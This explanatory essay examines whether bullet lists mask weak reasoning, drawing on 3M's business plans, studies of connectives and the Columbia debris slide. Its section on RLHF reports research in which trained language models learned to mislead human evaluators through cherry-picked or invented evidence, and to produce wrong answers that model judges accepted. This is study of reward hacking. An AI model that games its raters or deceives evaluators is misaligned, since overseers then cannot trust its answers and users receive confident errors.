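# Do bullet points and structured layout hide weak reasoning?

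## What the argument claims and how it can be tested

Structured layout uses headings, bullet points, numbered lists, bold labels and tables to divide a text into separate items that a reader can scan. Business plans, presentation slides, military briefings and AI chatbot answers all rely on it. Since the late 1990s, critics have argued that it damages reasoning. They say a list lets a writer put claims side by side without explaining how one leads to another, and that the tidy result looks more thorough than it is. Defenders reply that lists are quicker to read and that people reason badly in paragraphs too.

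An invented case shows what the critics have in mind. A town council asks whether opening its library on Sundays would bring in more visits, and a consultant (or a chatbot) sends back this:

> **Sunday opening: assessment**
>
> - **Demand:** 80% of the visitors we surveyed last Saturday would use the library on a Sunday.
> - **Staffing:** Two part-time assistants can cover the shift.
> - **Cost:** The shift fits within the current budget.
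> - **Precedent:** The next town's library already opens on Sundays.
>
> **Conclusion:** Sunday opening will increase total visits.

The conclusion does not follow, even if every item is true and the headings are the ones a councillor would expect. The survey reached people who already come on Saturdays, and if they switch to Sundays, total visits will stay the same. Staffing and cost affect whether the library can open, not how many people will visit. An author writing this out as a sentence would need something like "total visits will rise because Saturday's visitors would come on Sundays as well", but nobody asked those visitors whether they would come on both days.

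"Because" in that sentence is a connective, a word or phrase, such as "unless" or "therefore," that shows how two claims are related. Fragmentation means splitting an argument into separate items so that these connectives drop out. The library answer illustrates the complaint about fragmentation but cannot establish it, since a careless author could have written the full sentence, including "because," and still missed the problem.

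### Three claims that need separate evidence

The complaint combines three claims. The first is that lists let writers skip reasoning. For example, a writer can list a survey result and a conclusion without deciding whether the result supports the conclusion, because no sentence has to connect them. The second is that readers take structured layout as a sign of thorough work. The third is that layout masks errors, meaning that readers notice an error less often in that layout than in plain prose with the same content.

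Any of these can hold without the others. A writer may skip a step in a list and the reader may notice the gap, perhaps faster than in a paragraph, where smooth wording can make it easy to miss. A careful writer may reason through the argument in prose, have an assistant turn it into slides, and end up with a mistake that the audience misses. A reader may give a bulleted answer a higher mark because it is easy to scan, yet still catch every mistake in it. This last case is a format preference, which means rating the same content higher because of its layout, whether or not the reader misses any errors.

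A count of missing connectives in a set of business plans is evidence about writers, not about what readers notice. A survey in which people call bulleted answers more thorough is evidence about their impressions. An accident inquiry that faults a slide, as the 2003 inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia did, provides one document and one outcome, with no prose version for comparison.

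In practice, too, people can notice an error without changing their rating. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that assesses teaching videos, gave experts some of the system's verdicts with errors that researchers had deliberately planted. The experts caught 44% of the errors but revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of the cases where the system was right. The revisions alone would therefore suggest that the experts had noticed very few of the errors.

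### How ratings train language models

Ratings can change the answers language models give, because developers train the models on them. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the basic recipe. Developers start with a model that can already follow questions. They then collect judgments from raters, people who score or compare its answers, typically by showing them two answers to one question and asking which is better. A model judge, a language model used to score or compare answers, can do the same work more cheaply. Next, the developers train a reward model on these preferences to give any answer a numerical score. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

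The reward model's training objective, as Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) give it in *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for reward models, is to make this quantity small on average:

−log σ( R(chosen answer) − R(rejected answer) )

R is the score, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises above the rejected one's. Whether an answer is true affects this quantity only through the rater's choice. Lambert points out that the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative shown, so it may just be less incorrect. If a rater misses the gap in the library answer's reasoning and prefers it to a sound paragraph, the reward model learns to score answers like the library one above answers like the paragraph, and the language model learns to write more answers like the library one.

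Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using small models of that period, that training can exploit what raters miss. They trained a model to answer questions about long passages, then gave human evaluators three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. Training barely improved the answers, but the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The trained model had picked up habits such as cherry-picking or inventing evidence. The experiment did not vary layout, so it does not show whether bullets contribute to what raters miss.

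Model judges have the same weakness when they have no answer key. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), a strong judge accepted an answer that ended by adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), training against a judge without an answer key produced wrong answers, and a strict panel of other judges from three model families still accepted 55% of them.

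Not every missed error does this much damage. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty scoring in training and concluded that random errors mostly slow learning down. Errors tied to a property of the answer, such as its format or a keyword, are worse, because the model can learn to produce that property. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a similar difference. When a judge wrongly rewarded a single answer, the trained model memorised it for that question only, but when a judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, the model refused 98% of new questions of that kind. A rater who occasionally misses errors at random is therefore a smaller problem than one who reliably misses errors in lists, since a language model can put almost any answer into a list.

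### The four-version test

Researchers can test whether heavy formatting masks weak reasoning by preparing four versions of the same content: correct prose, flawed prose, correct text with heavy formatting, and flawed text with heavy formatting. Heavy formatting means frequent headings, bullets, bold text or tables, which chatbots usually produce with a markup language called Markdown. Both flawed versions contain the same planted error. Readers mark any mistakes they see, and each reader sees only one version of each item, because someone who has found the error once will find it again. Researchers repeat this over many items and compare how often readers mark mistakes in each version.

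The figures below are invented. Case A and case B are two ways the formatted versions might turn out.

| Invented figures | Prose | Heavy formatting, case A | Heavy formatting, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed version: readers who catch the planted error | 60% | 45% | 45% |
| Correct version: readers who report an error that is not there | 20% | 20% | 5% |

Masking is 60 minus 45, or 15 points, in both cases, but the second row suggests different causes. In case A, readers complain about sound answers as often as before but catch fewer flawed ones, so they have become worse at telling the two apart. In case B, they complain less about both sound and flawed answers. The gap between the rows in case B is 40 points, the same as in prose, which suggests that formatting has made readers more trusting rather than worse at telling sound answers from flawed ones. Telling readers to be more suspicious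 might therefore help in case B, but would mostly add false alarms in case A.

Leaving out the correct versions has misled researchers before. Several studies of *Bad News*, an online game meant to teach people to recognise misinformation, reported that players trusted fake headlines less afterwards. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) describe a reanalysis which found that, with two exceptions, players had become warier of all news and no better at telling true from false. They followed up one of the exceptions in their own experiment, swapping the sets of headlines between the before and after tests for half of the 150 participants, and found no improvement there either. They also warn that a simple difference between two averages still reflects general wariness as well as ability. They recommend collecting answers on a scale and comparing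 the rates of hits and false alarms at every point on it.

A test also fails if it leaves out the flawed versions, because readers then have no errors to miss. In the fact-checking task of *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the AI always gave the correct answer, which suits a study of how detail and confidence change people's minds but can't show whether readers miss errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used both correct and wrong answers. Adding an explanation that argued for the AI's answer raised acceptance of correct answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, which looks like a success on its own, but acceptance of wrong answers also rose, from 54.2% to 58.0%. With 25 people per condition and four wrong answers each, that second rise rests on about 100 judgments per condition and could easily be chance. Detecting the hypothetical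 drop from 60% to 45% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 170 independent judgments of flawed answers in each layout.

Suppose researchers ask raters only for a score out of seven. Correct answers get 5.0 as prose and 5.5 as lists, while flawed answers get 4.0 as prose and 4.5 as lists (these figures are again invented). Formatting adds half a point whether or not the answer is correct, and raters still deduct a full point for the flaw. This pattern shows a preference for formatting, but it isn't evidence of masking. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports this kind of preference in both people and models. If formatting had raised the scores of flawed answers more than those of correct ones, masking would be a possible explanation. But raters might also have seen the error and forgiven it, so the researchers would still have to ask what they noticed.

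A format preference can do harm even when it masks no errors. If the bonus for lists rises from half a point to 1.2, the flawed list scores 5.2 and the correct paragraph scores 5.0. The rater has noticed the error and deducted points for it, but still picks the wrong answer. The effect on training is much the same as if the rater had missed the error, but teaching raters to check more carefully would not fix it.

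### What can spoil the comparison

RM-Bench comes closest to this test for reward models. Liu and colleagues wrote correct and flawed answers to each question and put both into three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed Markdown. But the two detailed styles differ in length as well as layout. Correct chat answers averaged 351 tokens (words or pieces of words) in detailed plain text and 423 in Markdown, and correct mathematics answers averaged 500 and 720. A reader or a model may miss more errors in a longer text because there is more to check, or may favor it because it seems to cover more. A fair test has to match the lengths, or add a long prose version to measure the effect of length alone.

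Reformatting also changes what a text contains. A language model was told to strip the Markdown from RM-Bench's answers without changing their content, but the correct answers to safety questions shrank from 385 tokens to 172, probably too large a drop to come from removing Markdown symbols alone. Lambert illustrates format with two answers to a question about sleeping better. The plain one is a single sentence about regular bedtimes, caffeine and a quiet, dark room. The formatted one adds advice on alcohol, dimming the lights and when to see a clinician. Someone may prefer the formatted answer for this extra advice rather than for its layout.

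When a language model rewrites a text to change one attribute, it tends to correct typos or shift the tone as well. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) partly corrects for this by rewriting twice. Applied to layout, the method would turn prose into a list and the list back into prose, then compare the list with the second prose version, because the model has rewritten both. The side effects cancel if they are the same in both directions. That is doubtful for lists, because turning prose into bullets tends to remove connectives, and turning bullets back into prose forces the model to invent some.

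Connectives such as "because" are a harder problem, since critics consider their loss part of what lists do. If researchers keep every connective in the bulleted version, they measure the effect of layout but not of fragmentation. If they let the connectives go, they measure lists as people really write them, but the content changes too, and the planted error may change with it. Both experiments are worth running, though the first could find no effect even if ordinary lists do hide weak reasoning, and the second could find an effect that the bullets themselves didn't cause.

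The reader's expertise can also affect whether a test detects masking. Palod and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with each problem. When shown only an answer, participants who said they knew the solution judged the answer correctly 80.0% of the time, while those who thought they might solve the problem given time did so 47.4% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. A test might therefore find no masking because its readers already know the answer and catch the error in any layout, or because they cannot follow the subject and miss the error in every layout.

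Professional standing is a poor guide to which group a reader belongs in. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about predatory publishing, describes an experiment in which researchers planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. On average, the reviewers found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine. Researchers testing layout would do better to measure how many errors readers catch in the prose versions than to rely on job titles.

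## 3M's business plans and the logical links a list leaves out

An early source for the claim that lists let writers skip reasoning is 3M, the American manufacturer of Post-it Notes. Gordon Shaw, who directed planning there, critiqued hundreds of the company's business plans and began to suspect that bullet points were a big part of what was wrong with them. *Strategic Stories*, which he wrote with Brown and Bromiley for the May–June 1998 *Harvard Business Review*, argued that bullets let planners believe they have planned when they have only listed things worth doing. Edward Tufte later used the article in his case against presentation slides.

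### Three complaints about the plans

The first complaint was that the items were generic. One 3M business unit proposed three "major strategies": reduce high delivered costs, develop and introduce new products faster, and increase responsiveness. Almost any manufacturer could adopt the same plan. "Increase responsiveness" might be a real strategy if it meant delivering on time in an industry where everyone else delivers late, but the executives reviewing the plan could not tell whether it meant that.

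The second was that bullets leave relationships unstated. According to Shaw and his co-authors, a list can express only three relations between its items. Sequence puts them in order of time, as in a recipe. Priority ranks them by importance. Membership of a set shows that they belong together, as on a shopping list, but not how. The three leave out cause, condition and concession. A list can also show only one of them at a time, so the numbers in "1. Hire staff, 2. Open the shop" cannot show both what comes first and what matters most.

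This is a little too strict, because indentation and headings can also show how items are related. The 3M planners indented six items under "reduce high delivered costs", so readers will take them as ways to reduce costs. But the indentation doesn't show whether the unit needs all six or whether one would interfere with another.

The third complaint was about unstated assumptions. A standard five-year plan might aim to raise market share by 25%, raise profits by 30% and introduce ten new products a year. Shaw and colleagues sketched three businesses that would fit this list:

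- Better marketing raises market share, the larger share raises profits through economies of scale, and the profits pay for new products.
- New products raise market share and profits together.
- Windfall profits pay for advertising and product development, which buy market share.

The two businesses require different decisions. If product development falls a year behind, the first loses the last step of its plan, while the second loses the whole plan. An executive who doesn't know which business the planners mean can't judge how serious the delay is.

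### The narrative plan and the evidence for it

As a remedy, they proposed writing plans as stories. The planner first describes the market and the competitors, then the problem the company faces, then how the company will overcome it. Their example is Global Fleet Graphics, the 3M division that makes logos and markings for lorries, aircraft and buildings. Written as a list, its 1992 plan might have been to raise market share from 40% to 50%, regain leadership in product development and increase sales closings by 50%.

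In the narrative version, 3M's patents are expiring while three competitors sell at low prices. 3M has higher overheads, so it cannot win on price without a technological lead. It therefore plans to develop new films and adhesives and to store and send images digitally, which would cut delivery from up to four weeks to as little as three hours. The planners concede that rivals may copy the digital storage, but say that this will take time and that patents will protect other parts of the plan. A reader can question each step, for instance by asking how quickly a rival could build the same storage system.

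The article is a practitioners' account with no control group. Shaw and his co-authors did not count how many plans had each fault, or ask planners to write the same plan as both a list and a narrative for reviewers to compare. The Fleet Graphics example compares three lines, which they wrote as an illustration, with a narrative of many paragraphs that includes competitors' market shares, costs and dates. A longer list could also have included those details.

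The planners may also have done the reasoning and left it off the page. The unit that wanted to "increase responsiveness" had good managers, by the article's own account, who could probably have supplied the detail if asked. If so, the omission is still a problem for the people who have to approve the plan or carry it out, but it is weaker evidence that lists stop their writers from reasoning.

One 3M manager said of narrative plans, "If there's a flaw in the logic, it glares right out at you." The Fleet Graphics story is a reason to doubt this. The condensed version in the article gives no reason why new products and training should raise sales closings by 50% rather than 20%, and it doesn't identify which competitors will lose the ten points of market share that 3M hopes to gain. Both gaps are easy to miss because the rest of the story is coherent.

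### Five sentences turned into bullets

An invented example shows which links disappear. The manager of a clinic writes:

> Patients miss appointments because they have to book three weeks ahead. Saturday sessions would shorten the wait. We can run them only if we hire a second nurse. Although the nurse would cost £40,000 a year, missed appointments cost us £60,000. We should therefore hire the nurse and start Saturday sessions.

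The argument contains a cause ("because"), a condition ("only if"), a concession ("although") and a conclusion ("therefore"). For the board meeting, the manager shortens it:

> - Missed appointments: £60,000 a year
> - Three-week wait
> - Saturday sessions: shorter wait
> - Second nurse: £40,000 a year
> - **Recommendation:** Saturday sessions

Both figures are still there, and nothing in the list is false. But a colleague could have produced the same list from a different argument:

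> Patients wait three weeks because so many miss appointments and have to book again. Saturday sessions would shorten the wait, since people who work all week would turn up. Our current nurse can run them in place of the Wednesday sessions, so we need a second nurse only if demand grows. Although missed appointments cost us £60,000 a year, that does not justify spending £40,000 on a nurse we may never need. We should therefore start Saturday sessions without hiring anyone.

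| Link missing from the list | First argument | Second argument |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Long waits make patients miss appointments | Missed appointments make the wait longer |
| Condition | Saturday sessions need a second nurse | The clinic needs a second nurse only if demand grows |
| Concession | The nurse is expensive but worth it | Missed appointments are expensive, but hiring is still not worth it |
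| Conclusion | Hire, then open on Saturdays | Open on Saturdays without hiring |

The two accounts of the cause could both be partly right, since long waits and missed appointments may make each other worse, but the two accounts of staffing contradict each other. One board member could vote for the list believing that it includes a £40,000 salary, and another believing that it avoids one. Shaw and his co-authors noticed that lists are attractive in company politics because people with different views can all accept the same one.

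The full sentences also help the board check the manager's reasoning. "Although" shows that the manager is comparing the £40,000 with the £60,000, and a board member may work out that the nurse's post pays for itself only if Saturday sessions prevent two-thirds of the loss from missed appointments. The manager has given no reason to think they would. A reader of the list could do the same sum, but would first have to guess that the manager meant one figure to justify the other.

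### The premise behind "because"

Even the full sentence "Patients miss appointments because they have to book three weeks ahead" depends on an unstated premise, a claim that the reasoning needs but the writer has not spelled out. Here, it is the general belief that people are more likely to miss appointments they booked long before. Cozijn, Noordman and Vonk (2011), in *Propositional Integration and World-Knowledge Inference*, say that a sentence of the form "p because q" implies that if q, then p. In their example, a man has a long delay on his way to work because there is a traffic jam, and the premise is that traffic jams lead to delays.

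When a writer supports a claim with "because", readers who know the subject can check the premise against what they know and catch a bad one. Readers who don't, they suggest, will conclude that the premise is apparently true, since the writer relies on it, and will add it to their knowledge even if it is wrong.

Without the "because", readers have to supply both the link and the premise, using only their own beliefs and habits. Murray (1997), in *Connectives and narrative text*, gave 44 students single sentences, such as one about a man cleaning the house for his girlfriend's visit, and asked them to write the next sentence. When the students had no connective to start with, 47% of their sentences stated a result or conclusion, 28% added related information and 25% stated a contrast or something unexpected. When they started with a word like "therefore" or "so", the share of results was about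 the same, at 46%. When they started with a word like "but" or "however", the share of contrasts rose to 77%.

People seem to look for causes without prompting, but they need a word like "but" to expect an exception. *Processing and Understanding Discourse Relations and Connectives*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the difference with a pair of sentences: "Mary was very happy. She won the competition." Readers can supply the missing "because" themselves, but if Mary lost the competition, they are puzzled until the writer adds "although".

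Reading times fit this pattern, though not perfectly. Tsilimos and Ozubko (2023), in *The Effect of the Nature of the Adversative Relations*, had 60 people read pairs of clauses joined by "but" or separated by a full stop. Without "but", readers took about a quarter longer over the second clause when it merely contrasted with the first, and about twice as long when it went against what the first would lead them to expect, as in "Ben speaks very little. He has strong opinions". However, their examples with and without "but" use different sentences, which may explain some of the gap. Marchal, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *The facilitating effect of connectives across relations and languages*, found that connectives sped up reading more when they marked a concession than when they marked a result in German, but not in English.

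This suggests that board members reading the clinic's list will probably guess that the wait and the missed appointments are connected, though they may mistake which causes which. They are less likely to realise that the nurse's salary is an objection the manager has already considered and answered. However, Murray's students were continuing stories, and a column of bullets may make readers expect an inventory with no causes in it.

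### What connectives do for readers

In 1994 Millis and Just had people read two-clause sentences with or without "because" and then answer questions about them. With "because", readers answered faster and more accurately, and they recognised the verb from the first clause more quickly when tested at the end of the sentence. But as Cozijn and colleagues point out, each question was about only one clause, never the relation between the two. The sentences also had no surrounding text, and some of the causes were far-fetched.

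To test the relation itself, Cozijn and colleagues wrote 24 short everyday stories in Dutch and either joined the key clauses with "because" or separated them with a full stop. After each story, readers judged a statement of the unstated premise, such as "A traffic jam leads to a delay". In the second of two experiments, readers given "because" read the middle of the second clause 39 milliseconds faster than with the full stop and the end 34 milliseconds slower, then confirmed the premise 89 milliseconds sooner. The researchers concluded that "because" first helps readers fit the clauses together and then makes them stop to work out the premise and check it.

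This is the best support here for the idea that connectives make readers examine a step. But every premise in those 24 stories was true and familiar, so the experiment cannot show whether "because" helps anyone reject a false one. Earlier experiments by Noordman, Vonk and Kempff (1992) suggest that the word is often not enough to make readers examine the premise. Their texts covered unfamiliar topics, such as the propellants in spray cans. Readers registered the causal link but did not work out the premise as they read, unless the researchers had told them to look for inconsistencies. A busy executive skimming a narrative plan from an unfamiliar division may be closer to the readers who had no such instruction.

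In *The Role of Coherence Relations and Their Linguistic Markers in Text Processing*, Sanders and Noordman (2000) studied the relation between two facts separately from the words that signal it. In some of their texts, one sentence gave the solution to a problem in another (a street has been dangerous to cross for years, and the council decides to build a subway). In others, it only added a fact (the council will build a subway, and new traffic lights will go up nearby). Each kind of text had a version with a phrase that signalled the relation and a version without one. Participants read the texts, judged whether statements had appeared in them and wrote down what they remembered.

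The problem-and-solution texts were quicker to read and easier to remember. The signalling phrases also sped up reading but didn't affect how much people recalled. So if the items in a list form a problem and its solution, and readers can see that, they may remember nearly as much without the connective.

Recall is a narrow measure, though. *The Role of Connectives in Text Comprehension* (Ben-Anath, 2005) reviews a 1983 study in which Loman and Mayer gave people explanatory passages with or without signals of causal relations. Readers of the signalled passages remembered the central ideas and were better at using them to solve problems, while the other readers tended to remember the beginning and the end. *Linguistics markers of coherence improve text comprehension in functional contexts* (Sanders, Land and Mulder, 2007) reports that explicit links also helped readers in a business meeting,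 a setting much closer to 3M's.

Connectives can make a text more persuasive as well as clearer. According to the textbook chapter's summary of a 2008 study by Kamalski, Sanders and Lentz, connectives that linked facts in the world made persuasive texts more convincing than versions without connectives. Connectives that marked a conclusion as the writer's own put readers on their guard and made the texts less persuasive. A planner who turns a bad plan from a list into a story full of factual-sounding "becauses" might therefore win more support for it.

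### When gaps help

Missing links can even be useful. McNamara et al. (1996), in *Are Good Texts Always Better*, gave students several versions of a science text. In their first experiment, junior high school students did better with versions that explained more and were more coherent overall. In the second, the researchers separately varied the connections between neighbouring sentences and the coherence of the whole text. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the well-connected text, but knowledgeable students could learn more from the less connected one. McNamara et al. proposed that the gaps made these students work out the relations for themselves. Editing Research's *How Less Clarity Could Improve Active Processing* (2022), a university summary of the work, suggests that textbook authors might use fewer words like "therefore" for this reason. Tests of the idea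 have had mixed results, and in some, the connectedness of the text made no difference.

Terse plans may have made 3M's senior managers think harder, since the managers presumably resembled the knowledgeable students. But a gap in a biology text has a correct answer that a student who knows some biology can find, whereas the targets for market share, profits and new products can be linked in at least three plausible ways. An executive could think hard about the list and arrive at a sensible plan that the list's writers never had in mind.

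### Lists that keep their connectives

The experiments on connectives all changed the wording of running prose. A set of five studies published in 2014 tested bullets directly, using health flyers, direct-mail letters and recipes. The comparison versions had the same text, but with the items run together in a paragraph. In three of the studies, readers remembered the items better when they had bullets, although the advantage was smaller when the items were of different kinds. In two, readers of the bulleted version remembered less of the text around the list. In another two, bullets made readers rate the text more favourably, which is a preference for the format.

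Poorer memory for the text around a list matters for business plans. A planner may list three targets and explain in the next paragraph how one leads to another, but colleagues may remember the targets and forget the explanation. This is an extrapolation from flyers and recipes, which contain little argument, and none of these results concerns whether readers noticed a mistake.

Defenders of lists have a simpler reply to the whole complaint, which is that a bullet can hold a complete sentence. The clinic manager could have written:

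> - Patients miss appointments because they have to book three weeks ahead.
> - Saturday sessions would shorten the wait, but we can run them only if we hire a second nurse.
> - Although the nurse would cost £40,000 a year, missed appointments cost us £60,000.
> - We should therefore hire the nurse and start Saturday sessions.

This is clearly different from the colleague's argument, and the doubtful comparison between £40,000 and £60,000 is as easy to spot as it was in the paragraph. People who write lists tend to fragment their arguments, probably because they expect bullets to be short, but they can avoid this without giving up bullets. People can also fragment an argument in prose. Shaw and his co-authors warn that a narrative plan is no improvement if it only joins bullets with "and then".

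That warning makes it harder to tell what helped at 3M. Planners who switched to narratives changed the layout and also had to explain, perhaps for the first time, how their plan would work. 3M could have tested whether the explanation was enough without the narrative by asking some planners for bullets in full sentences, with every "because" and "only if" written out.

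## The Columbia debris slide

The best-known example used to argue against bullet points is a slide that Boeing engineers made in January 2003, while the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit with a damaged wing. The slide was about how much damage a piece of foam could have done, and its most important number was on the last line. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

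Edward Tufte, a Yale expert on presenting information, criticised the slide in detail, and the official inquiry printed his notes in its report. The slide is bad, but the inquiry's record of who saw what, and when, gives several reasons to doubt that it affected the outcome.

### The foam strike and the Crater model

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the foam came off the shuttle's external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. Tiles protected the underside of the wing from heat, and reinforced carbon-carbon panels protected its front edge. The foam made a hole in the front edge, and during re-entry on 1 February, hot air entered through the hole and melted the wing's aluminium structure.

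NASA staff saw the strike on film the day after launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Engineers from NASA and its contractors Boeing and United Space Alliance formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage. They reported to Don McCormack, who managed the Mission Evaluation Room, the engineering support group for Mission Control. McCormack reported to the Mission Management Team, the senior managers in charge of the flight, and Linda Ham chaired their meetings.

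For the tiles, the engineers used a Boeing model called Crater, an equation that predicts how deep a piece of debris will go. Its main part is:

depth = k × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V\*)^(2/3)

L, d and ρ are the debris's length, diameter and density. V is its speed at right angles to the tile, V\* is the speed it needs to break the tile's coating, and k accounts for the tile's strength and density. Other things being equal, tripling the debris's length and diameter triples the depth of the hole.

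Engineers normally used Crater for small debris, mostly ice falling off the tank. They had checked it against tests with pieces up to 3 cubic inches in volume and 2 inches across. The foam that hit Columbia was within the tested range for speed and density, but the analysts modelled it as a cylinder 6 inches across. The board says nobody knows how precise Crater is outside its tested limits.

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile, which would have exposed the aluminium underneath. The team discounted this result for two reasons. In tests, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the debris made, so engineers regarded it as "conservative". Crater also did not account for a dense layer at the bottom of each tile, which is much stronger than the rest. The engineers judged that the foam had not reached the wing's skin. But the tests had used only small pieces of debris, and nobody had tested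 the engineers' judgment about the dense layer with debris of this size.

### The slide, line by line

The board reproduced the slide on page 191 of its report. It has a title and ten lines of text below it:

| Text on the slide | What it means, or leaves unclear |
|---|---|
| "Review Of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration" | Crater was cautious in the old tests. The title is not about the damage to Columbia. |
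| "The existing SOFI on tile test data used to create Crater was reviewed…" | SOFI is spray-on foam insulation, the material that hit the wing. |
| "Crater overpredicted penetration of tile coating significantly" | This is true of the small pieces in the tests. |
| "Initial penetration to described by normal velocity" | "To" is a slip, probably for "is". "Normal" means at right angles to the tile, not "usual". |
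| "Varies with volume/mass of projectile (e.g., 200ft/sec for 3cu. In)" | This seems to be the speed at which a small piece breaks the coating. |
| "Significant energy is required for the softer SOFI particle to penetrate…" | How much energy? Did this piece have it? |
| "Test results do show that it is possible at sufficient mass and velocity" | What is possible? What counts as sufficient? |
| "Conversely, once tile is penetrated SOFI can cause significant damage" | This is the first plain warning, on the eighth line of eleven. |
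| "Minor variations in total energy (above penetration level) can cause significant tile damage" | A small error in the foam's estimated size or speed could matter a lot. |
| "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database" | The tests do not cover this strike. |
| "Volume of ramp is 1920cu in vs 3 cu in for test" | The "ramp" is the part of the tank's insulation that the foam came from. |

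The slide's title does the most harm, because a manager who reads only "Indicates Conservatism" will probably conclude that the damage estimate is on the safe side. Tufte suggested changing the title to "Review of Test Data Indicates Irrelevance of Two Models".

The engineers used "significant" or "significantly" five times. Tufte pointed out that the meaning ranges from an effect in a largely irrelevant test to damage that would kill the crew. In "significantly outside of test database", it means a factor of several hundred. The "it" on the seventh line is also unclear. The board took it to mean damage to the tiles, but the line above suggests it means foam getting through the coating, which is only the first step towards such damage.

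The slide's hierarchy makes the decisive fact, the comparison of volumes, look minor. The board counted six levels for 11 simple sentences. The comparison is a sub-point of "Flight condition is significantly outside of test database", and that line has the same rank as the reassuring one about Crater's overprediction. Nothing on the slide shows that the later point undermines the earlier one.

Readers also have to work out for themselves how much larger the foam was than the test pieces. Boeing's analysts had two estimates of the foam's size, 20 by 20 by 2 inches (800 cubic inches) and 20 by 16 by 6 inches (1,920 cubic inches). The slide gives the larger one, which is 640 times the volume of the largest test piece, 3 cubic inches. The board later estimated 20 by 10 by 6 inches (1,200 cubic inches), which is 400 times the volume of that piece. Even the smallest of the three estimates is about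 270 times its volume, so the correction does not make the analysis sound.

The slide also leaves out the foam's estimated speed, so a reader could not compare it with the threshold of 200 feet per second that the slide gives. The analysts thought the foam had hit at about 750 feet per second and at an angle of less than 20 degrees. At 20 degrees, its speed at right angles to the tile would have been 750 × sin 20°, or about 257 feet per second. If the fifth line means what it seems to, that is above the speed at which a piece of only 3 cubic inches could break the coating.

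Bullet points did not cause all of these problems. In Tufte's online discussion *Columbia Accident Investigation Board* (2003), Karl Keller, a communications consultant, replied that the unclear "it" and the faulty logic would have been just as bad in a Word document. His point is fair for the title, the pronoun and the word "significant", but less convincing for the ranking of the lines and the missing link between the two main points. Full sentences would at least have made that link harder to leave out.

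### The same slide as two arguments

The facts on the slide support this argument:

> In tests with pieces of foam no bigger than 3 cubic inches, Crater predicted deeper damage than the foam caused, so it probably overestimates the damage from small pieces. The piece that hit Columbia may have been 640 times as big, so we cannot tell from these tests whether Crater's prediction for it is too high or too low. We cannot rule out serious damage to the wing, because foam that breaks through a tile's coating can cause it.

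But the team reached a different conclusion, and its argument was closer to this:

> The foam was up to 640 times as big as anything in the tests, but Crater overpredicted the damage in those tests, so the real damage will be less than Crater predicts, especially as the bottom layer of the tile is so strong.

Both arguments fit the slide, much as two opposite staffing plans fitted the clinic manager's list. In the second argument, "although" links the factor of 640 to the claim it undermines, and a manager might well have asked why tests on such small pieces should count. But anyone who rewrites the slide today knows how the flight ended, and so knows which number to put first.

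Boeing could also have given the warning in bullet points. David Glover, an advertising writer, suggested three in the same discussion: the tests used small pieces of foam, the real piece was much larger, and we don't know how much damage it could cause. He would have used a second slide to recommend finding out, for example with spy satellites or a spacewalk. His version is much clearer than Boeing's, although he put the foam at only 10 to 20 times the size of the test pieces.

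### What the two reviews said about slides

In a one-page box called "Engineering by Viewgraphs", the board wrote that engineers inevitably lose information when they condense an analysis to fit a slide, and that a senior manager could easily have read this one without realising that lives were at stake. NASA officials also gave the board similar slides during the investigation instead of the technical reports it expected. The board called the widespread use of slides instead of technical papers "an illustration of the problematic methods of technical communication at NASA".

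This is a criticism of how NASA recorded and passed on technical work. The board did not say that the slide caused the accident, and it did not mention slides in any of its 29 findings about decisions during the flight. One of those findings was that the team never fully presented its assumptions and uncertainties to McCormack's group or to Ham's. A written report could also have left these out, but engineers checking it would have had a better chance of noticing.

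Tufte called the board's experience "a fairly clean test" of PowerPoint and said it supported his view that the program is defective no matter who uses it. But the board did not compare slides and reports on the same work. Its members asked for technical detail, received slides and found them inadequate. That is good evidence that slides make poor technical records, but we can infer little from it about whether a manager would have spotted the problem with Crater sooner in a report.

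Two years later, NASA was still using slides in place of reports. The Return to Flight Task Group assessed how well NASA had carried out the board's recommendations. Seven of its members criticised this use of slides in an annex to the *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, published in August 2005 (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005). They had found engineering decisions, and the reasons for them, recorded only in PowerPoint charts or e-mails. Some requirements had gone from a presentation to approval with a cover letter and were never written into a formal document. When the group asked for data, NASA often sent a presentation without the engineering documents behind it.

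Crippen and colleagues accepted that PowerPoint is useful for talking points and limited data, but wrote that presentations should never replace "or even supplement" formal documentation. They also thought that many young engineers did not know how to write a formal report, or why they should.

Tufte later overstated this by citing it as a second review board's conclusion that technical reports are better than PowerPoint. The contents page of the final report (Return to Flight Task Group, 2005) lists the annex as "Individual Member Observations", and the seven members said their observations were "not a set of conclusions". They described missing paperwork and did not test whether slides had led anyone to miss an error.

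### What the managers saw and heard

The slide could have led to the crew's deaths only if it misled someone who could have acted on the truth. The board's own chronology does not fit very well with Tufte's notes in the inquiry report, which describe officials who were deciding whether to investigate the damage further and were satisfied by Boeing's slides.

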